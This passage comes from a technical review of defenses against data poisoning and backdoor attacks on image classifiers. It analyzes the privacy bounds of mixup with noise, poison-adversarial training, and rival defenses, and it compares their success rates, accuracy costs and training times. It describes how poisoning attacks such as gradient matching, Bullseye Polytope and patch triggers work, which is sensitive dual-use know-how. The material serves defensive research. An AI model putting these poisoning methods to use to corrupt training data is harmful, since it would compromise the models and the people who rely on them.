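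$$A\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\log 1+\frac{k}{n}\log e^{1/(k\sigma)}=\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{k\sigma}=\frac{1}{n\sigma}$$

Multiplying by $T=n$ gives $\varepsilon\ge 1/\sigma$ for every $k$. Mixing divides an image's influence on each mixture by $k$ but puts the image into $k$ times as many mixtures, so the two effects cancel. A sharper proof wouldn't help, because the formula gives the true worst case when all the other images are identical and $x_0$ is at distance 1 from them.

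Mixing does help compared with $k=1$ in the table, where the procedure draws single images at random and so may release many noisy copies of the same one. At a noise scale of 16/255, four-way mixing lowers ε by a factor of over 1,200. But a defender can avoid repeated copies without mixing, by adding noise to each image once. The authors say their theorem gives the usual $1/\sigma$ when $k=1$, but the loose bound does so only for $T=1$, when the procedure releases a single image instead of a whole training set.

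### How far the guarantee is from the experiments

At $k=4$ and a noise scale of 16/255, ε is about 211. Even against a single poison, Ma and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the attack fails with probability at least $e^{-211}$, which is less than one in $10^{91}$. Borgnia and colleagues plot ε for noise scales from 4/255 to 32/255 and mixtures of up to eight images, on an axis that runs from 5 to over a million. Every plotted value is thousands of times larger than the 0.0014 needed against 500 poisons.

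The real values of ε are much higher still, because CIFAR-10 images can be more than 1 apart. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so if these run from 0 to 1, two images can differ by up to 3,072 in total. Using that distance in the formula raises ε from 211 to about 600 million. Covering only changes within the perturbation bound of 16 would reduce the distance to about 193, but ε would still be 3,072 even if noise were added only once to each image.

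Two other details weaken the guarantee. The calculation assumes $T=50{,}000$ mixtures, enough for one pass through the data, but mixup normally draws new mixtures in every epoch, so ε would be 40 times as large over the 40 epochs of the gradient-matching tests. The proof also covers removing an image, but a poisoner alters one, which amounts to a removal and an addition and can double ε.

The theorem covers only the images, too, since the procedure adds no noise to the labels. This matters less for clean-label attacks.

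Adding more noise is impractical. For a single pass, ε is at least $1/\sigma$, so an ε of 0.0014 requires a $\sigma$ of about 720 under the theorem's assumption about distances. With the actual distances between CIFAR-10 images, the noise scale would have to be over two million times the full range of a pixel value.

Borgnia and colleagues answer that differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee and "in practice the worst case is rarely observed". Ma and colleagues had also found that their attacks on simpler private models did less damage than the bound allows, though they left open whether better attacks would reach it. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) likewise calls the bound loose, and cites an argument by Jagielski and Oprea that DP-SGD's resistance to poisoning may come from settings other than the noise. So noise may well protect a network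 better than the theorem guarantees. But the evidence for this comes from the tests, and a defender has no more proof against a new attack than with MaxUp alone.

### What the noise did in tests

The group repeated the CIFAR-10 test with an improved adaptive version of gradient matching, using mixtures of one to eight images and noise scales up to 32/255. They wrote that the theory predicts the attack's success "surprisingly well". They can only mean the general pattern, in which more mixing or more noise lowers both ε and the success rate, because the theory predicts no protection when ε is in the hundreds. The scale for success rates in their plot starts at about 20%, so mixup with noise apparently never stopped the attack completely.

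The paper's strongest result came from adding noise to MaxUp. With noise of scale 16/255, MaxUp "completely shuts down" the adaptive attack, which succeeds 20% of the time against MaxUp alone. But Theorem 2 doesn't apply to this combination, because MaxUp picks the worst of four cutouts of a single image instead of averaging random groups of images. The authors say they prove the benefit only for mixup.

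If the result comes from 20 trials, like the earlier ones, the attack's true success rate could still be substantial. The authors also don't explain how they improved the adaptive attack, so it's unclear whether the attacker averaged over many noise samples while adjusting the poisons, as a strong attacker would.

The paper plots the accuracy of MaxUp with noise but doesn't give the number. MaxUp alone lowers clean accuracy by six points, and adding noise to every training image probably lowers it further. Anyone considering this defense should first measure the loss on their own data.

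### Later work on mixing and privacy

Mixing images can sharply reduce accuracy when ε has to be small. In *NeuroMixGDP* (2024), Li, Cao and Yao tested DPMix, a 2019 method that averages groups of images and adds Gaussian noise. With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a network trained on the noisy mixtures reached 32.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.2% for the same network without privacy.

Mixing improves privacy under this guarantee because the guarantee allows a δ above zero. With Gaussian noise, the combined privacy loss of many mixtures then grows roughly with the square root of their number, so using an image in more mixtures, with a smaller weight in each, reduces the total loss. The images need equal weights, because random weights sometimes give one image nearly the whole mixture, and the noise alone must then be large enough to hide that image.

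Mixing more images also helps only up to a point. In *DP-CDA* (2024), which adds noise to mixed images and labels, larger mixtures need less noise for the same ε but blur the differences between classes, so an intermediate size works best.

Li and his co-authors avoided most of the accuracy loss by mixing the features that a pretrained network extracts from the images. With a large pretrained network, accuracy at ε = 8 rose to 90.8%. The method requires a feature extractor trained on other data, which would also have to be free of poison. They tested it against attacks on privacy, not poisoning. An ε of 8 is also too high for a useful guarantee, because with δ = 10⁻⁵, Ma and colleagues' bound gives no protection once the attacker has three poisons.

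Combining mixup with DP-SGD raises a different problem, because DP-SGD clips the gradient of each training example separately, but the gradient of a mixture depends on several examples. In slides for their method DP-Mix (2023), Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues report 72.5% accuracy for ordinary DP-SGD and only about 50% when it clips the gradients of pairs of images, with or without mixup. They instead mix several altered copies of the same image, so that each gradient still belongs to one example. This keeps the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD, but it no longer mixes poisoned images with clean ones to dilute the poison.

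## Training against poisons made during training

Mixing images and adding noise change the training data in the same way whatever the attacker does. For their third defense, Geiping and colleagues ran a poisoning attack inside the training process. In every batch, the defender makes new poisons against the current network and trains the network to give the right answers despite them. On the standard test, this poison-adversarial training stopped the adaptive attack in all trials and reduced accuracy less than MaxUp did. However, training took about 15 times as long as normal.

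### From adversarial examples to poisons

The method extends ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a network for attackers who alter the test image. With a perturbation bound of $b$, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le b}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\Delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here the attacker alters the same image that the network is supposed to get wrong. A poisoner alters one set of images, such as pictures of dogs, to change the answer for another image, such as an unaltered frog. The objective of Geiping and colleagues therefore has two images in it, a poison $x_p$ and a target $x_t$:

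$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_p+\Delta_p,\theta),\,y_p\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t+\Delta_t,\theta),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where }\Delta_p,\Delta_t\text{ minimise }\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_p+\Delta_p,\;x_t+\Delta_t,\;\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of whichever attack the defender trains against. For gradient matching, $\Delta_t$ is zero, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's alignment loss $\mathcal{B}$ from the first section. (The 2021 workshop version by Geiping and colleagues describes the attack as minimising the cosine similarity of the gradients. This must be a slip, since the attacker wants the gradients to point the same way.) If the defender sets $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ to minus the sum of the two ordinary losses, the objective reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

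Ordinary adversarial training is a poor defense against targeted poisoning. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, found that training with a perturbation bound of 4 cut the success rate of gradient matching from 65% to 2%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 92.3% to 66.5%. Liu and colleagues kept 92.03% accuracy, presumably with milder training, but the attack still succeeded 60% of the time.

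Hong, Carlini and Kurakin also tried the defense against Bullseye Polytope, an attack that arranges the poisons' features around those of the target. When only the last layer was retrained, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. They suspect that such poisons are already adversarial examples, so adversarial training may hardly change them.

### One batch, step by step

Suppose the batch has 128 images and the poison share $s$ is 0.75. The defender chooses this share, which is unrelated to the attacker's poison budget.

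1. Put each image in the poison group with probability $s$, and otherwise in the target group. On average, 96 images become poisons and 32 become stand-ins for the attacker's target.
2. Choose a wrong label for the stand-in targets. The workshop version uses the most common label in the poison group, because real attackers take their poisons from the class they want the target to end up in.
3. Run five steps of the attack on the poison group, using the network as it is at that moment.
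4. Discard the wrong labels, put the two groups back together, and take a normal training step on all 128 images with their original labels.

If the most common label is "dog", the third step alters the images in the poison group so that learning from them would make the network more likely to label the frogs among the stand-in targets "dog". The fourth step trains on those altered images and on the frogs, labelled "frog", at the same time. The network can lower both losses only by learning features that such small changes don't affect much. A real attacker who makes poisons for this network should then have more trouble aligning the gradients.

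The defender takes only five steps, far fewer than the attacker's 250 steps and eight restarts. But the defender attacks the actual network being trained, while the attacker has to guess what that network will be like. The defender also makes new poisons in every batch.

However, this objective trains the network to resist poisoning only indirectly. It adds the network's loss on the poisons to its loss on the targets. Neither term measures whether training on the poisons alone would have changed the target's label, which is the goal of the real attack. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

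The defender doesn't need any images known to be clean. With a poison budget of 1%, a batch of 128 contains one or two of the attacker's poisons on average. If one lands in the target group, the network trains on a slightly altered dog correctly labeled "dog". If it lands in the poison group, the defender's changes may spoil the attacker's. This reasoning assumes the labels are right. If the attacker has also changed labels, the fourth step trains the network on the wrong ones.

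### Mixup, cutout and CutMix as special cases

The objective does not require the defender's attack to be sophisticated, and Geiping and colleagues count mixup, cutout and CutMix as simple versions of their defense. For example, one crude way to poison a picture of a dog is to superimpose the target faintly on it, as the stronger form of Poison Frogs does. A defender who trains on poisons made this way is using mixup. Mixup's averaged label is also consistent with the defense, since training on it amounts to training on both original labels.

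Cutout and CutMix correspond to backdoor attacks with a patch. The defender's patch is blank in cutout and comes from another training image in CutMix.

These poisons take almost no time to make because they don't depend on the network. They are also much weaker than those made by gradient matching, which may be why mixup and CutMix protect so little against an adaptive attacker.

### Results with a poison share of 0.75

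In the standard test, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials without a defense. It never succeeded against poison-adversarial training, even when the attacker made the poisons on a private copy trained with the same defense and settings. However, zero successes in 20 trials don't rule out a substantial true success rate. Poison-adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.01% to 88.32%. MaxUp let more attacks succeed and lowered clean accuracy further.

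Geiping and colleagues also tried adapting the attack further, by applying the defense's own batch changes while adjusting the poisoned pixels. Unlike crops and flips, these changes made the attack weaker, because they left the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. An attacker with more computing time could instead average over many such changes at each step.

The group ran the defense against several other attacks:

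| Attack | What the victim trains | Poison success, no defense | Poison success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, pretrained | 75% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Gradient matching, variant | Last layer only | 95% | 0% |
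| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
| Convex Polytope | Last layer only | 90% | 40% |

The tests with a pretrained network were demanding because the attacker knew the exact parameters of the network, which the defender had trained with the defense. The MetaPoison test was easier for the defense because Geiping and colleagues used ready-made poisons that were not designed to counter it.

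Convex Polytope was the hardest attack to stop. Its results have standard errors of 10 and 16 points, which suggests only ten trials, so 40% probably means four successes. The true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. Most of the extra time must go into making the poisons, because each step of gradient matching computes a gradient and then differentiates it with respect to the pixels. If one such step takes about as long as three ordinary training steps, five of them add the time of fifteen ordinary steps, which roughly matches the measured slowdown.

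### Choosing the poison share

A larger $s$ gives more protection and costs more accuracy. Geiping and colleagues varied it in a test where the victim retrained only the last layer and the attacker used Bullseye Polytope. Two later papers varied it for networks trained from scratch against gradient matching: Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, and the work on friendly noise by Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives poison success, then clean accuracy:

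| Test | No defense | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, last layer only | 100% | 90%, 91.24% | 70%, 89.83% | 10%, 88.64% |
| Yang and colleagues, 40 epochs, bound of 8 | 25%, 92.48% | 4%, 91.48% | 1%, 90.67% | 0%, 87.97% |
| Yang and colleagues, 40 epochs, bound of 16 | 90%, 92.01% | 35%, 91.21% | 10%, 90.58% | 0%, 87.97% |
| Liu and colleagues, 80 epochs, bound of 16 | 75%, 93.50% | 15%, 93.27% | 10%, 92.83% | 0%, 91.29% |

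When the victim retrains only the last layer, the defense needs a share of 0.75 to help much. Filtering is the better choice in that case, since the two filters mentioned earlier stopped the attack completely and reduced accuracy less. But where a filter required the number of poisons, Geiping and colleagues supplied it, and a real defender wouldn't know that number.

For training from scratch, a share of 0.5 looks like a reasonable compromise. But neither later paper adapted its attack to poison-adversarial training, so a defender who expects a well-informed attacker can't rely on the lower success rates at 0.25 and 0.5. In one test, even the unadapted attack succeeded in 35% of trials at a share of 0.25.

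Some of Yang and colleagues' entries may not be new measurements. Their undefended results at a bound of 16 match those of Geiping and colleagues to the last digit, and the accuracy at a share of 0.75 is 87.97% for both bounds. Liu and colleagues report standard errors that are too small. For a 15% success rate over 20 trials, they give 2.85 points instead of the usual formula's 8, because they divide the variance rather than the standard deviation by the square root of 20.

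### Patches: the defender has to guess the trigger

To defend against a backdoor, the defender pastes a patch onto both groups in the batch and trains on all the images with their original labels. The patch appears on dogs labelled "dog" and on frogs labelled "frog", so the network learns to ignore it. The defender uses random patches instead of optimising them.

The workshop version reported that this cut backdoor success from 87.38% to 12.93% with a poison share of 0.5. The 2022 revision omits that result and reports a more detailed, less favourable test with two kinds of trigger: a patch of random noise and a logo. After training on noise patches, the logo trigger still succeeded 66% of the time. Training on patches cut from other images, which amounts to CutMix, lowered the success rate of both triggers to about 26%.

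Learning to ignore noise patches evidently doesn't teach a network to ignore patches in general. Pieces of photographs vary much more in colour and shape, which may be why training on them also helped against the logo. A defender who doesn't know the trigger should therefore train on patches that are as varied as possible. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* similarly reports that ordinary adversarial training with the usual kinds of perturbation stops only certain trigger patterns.

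The defense also gave only partial protection against an older backdoor attack that keeps its trigger out of the training images. When the victim retrained the last layer, the defense lowered the attack's success rate from 55.59% to 24.78%.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin warn that a network trained against one poisoning attack could overfit to it and remain vulnerable to others. They compared their defense with ordinary adversarial training instead of testing this. The logo result is the clearest evidence for their concern.

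### What the rival papers measured

Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each proposed a faster defense, so they had a reason to emphasise how slow this one is, but both groups did measure it to be slow. On the same type of graphics card, Yang and colleagues needed 15 minutes to train for 40 epochs without a defense and 2 hours 26 minutes with this one at a poison share of 0.75. That is about ten times as long, compared with fifteen times in the original paper.

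Their rival, EPIC, groups the images of each class by their gradients every few epochs and drops any image whose gradient has no close neighbours. They compared the two defenses on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, using ready-made Bullseye Polytope poisons:

| Defense | Poison success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 61.80% | 1 hour |
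| Poison-adversarial training, s = 0.5 | 0% | 53.54% | 7 hours |
| EPIC | 0% | 57.50% | 1 hour |

The loss of over eight points is much larger than on CIFAR-10, although the share of poisons was lower. With 200 classes, a batch contains few images of any one class, so the poisons made during training rarely resemble a real attack, in which all the poisons come from one class. It is unclear whether this explains the loss, since Yang and colleagues tested only one setting. They used ten poisoned datasets, so zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

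EPIC did worse in a later test. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found that on TinyImageNet it left Bullseye Polytope's success rate at 30%, the same as without a defense, and lowered accuracy from 61.53% to 55.69%. Chance could explain much of the difference in poison success between the two tests, since one had ten trials and the other twenty. On CIFAR-10, EPIC limited gradient matching's success rate to between 5% and 10%, but it did so by discarding about 40% of the training images. Han and colleagues compared their own method with seven earlier defenses, but not with poison-adversarial training.

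Liu and colleagues found that the method lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points with a poison share of 0.75 and 80 epochs of training, compared with 3.7 points in the original 40-epoch test. Longer training seems to recover part of the loss, but it makes the defense even slower. Training took four and a half hours, while their friendly-noise defense took 37 minutes. Friendly noise also reached 0% poison success, with 91.52% accuracy. The two defenses have similar accuracy and differ mainly in speed.

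Liu and colleagues adapted only Sleeper Agent, and only to their own defense. The two zeros for gradient matching are therefore not equivalent, because Geiping and colleagues tested against an attacker who had trained with the defense, while the friendly-noise result comes from an attacker who hadn't prepared for it.

### Availability attacks on ordinary adversarial training

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary adversarial training can fail against availability attacks even when its perturbation bound is at least as large as the attacker's. Researchers had long regarded it as the strongest defense under that condition. The paper's attack alters the training images so that the features of different classes become entangled, which makes the images less useful for any kind of training. With a bound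 of 8 for both sides, the attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data would have.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, had already found a different weakness. Their attack leaves the network reasonably accurate on ordinary images but removes the resistance to altered test images that adversarial training is supposed to provide. The attack strengthens faint features that are correlated with the right label, so the network learns to depend on features that an attacker can easily disturb at test time.

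Tao and colleagues prove that doubling the defender's bound is enough to prevent this. If the poisoner moved a training image by at most $b$, then changing the original by at most $b$ at test time gives an image within $2b$ of the poisoned copy, so training with a bound of $2b$ covers it. In practice they recommend a bound of 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's.

Neither attack is a direct test of poison-adversarial training, which trains on different perturbations and is meant for targeted and backdoor attacks. Wen and colleagues aimed to lower overall accuracy instead. Their result shows that matching the attacker's perturbation bound does not guarantee protection when the attacker has a different goal from the one the defender trained against. To defend against availability attacks, a defender would have to choose an $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ that represents them and test it separately.
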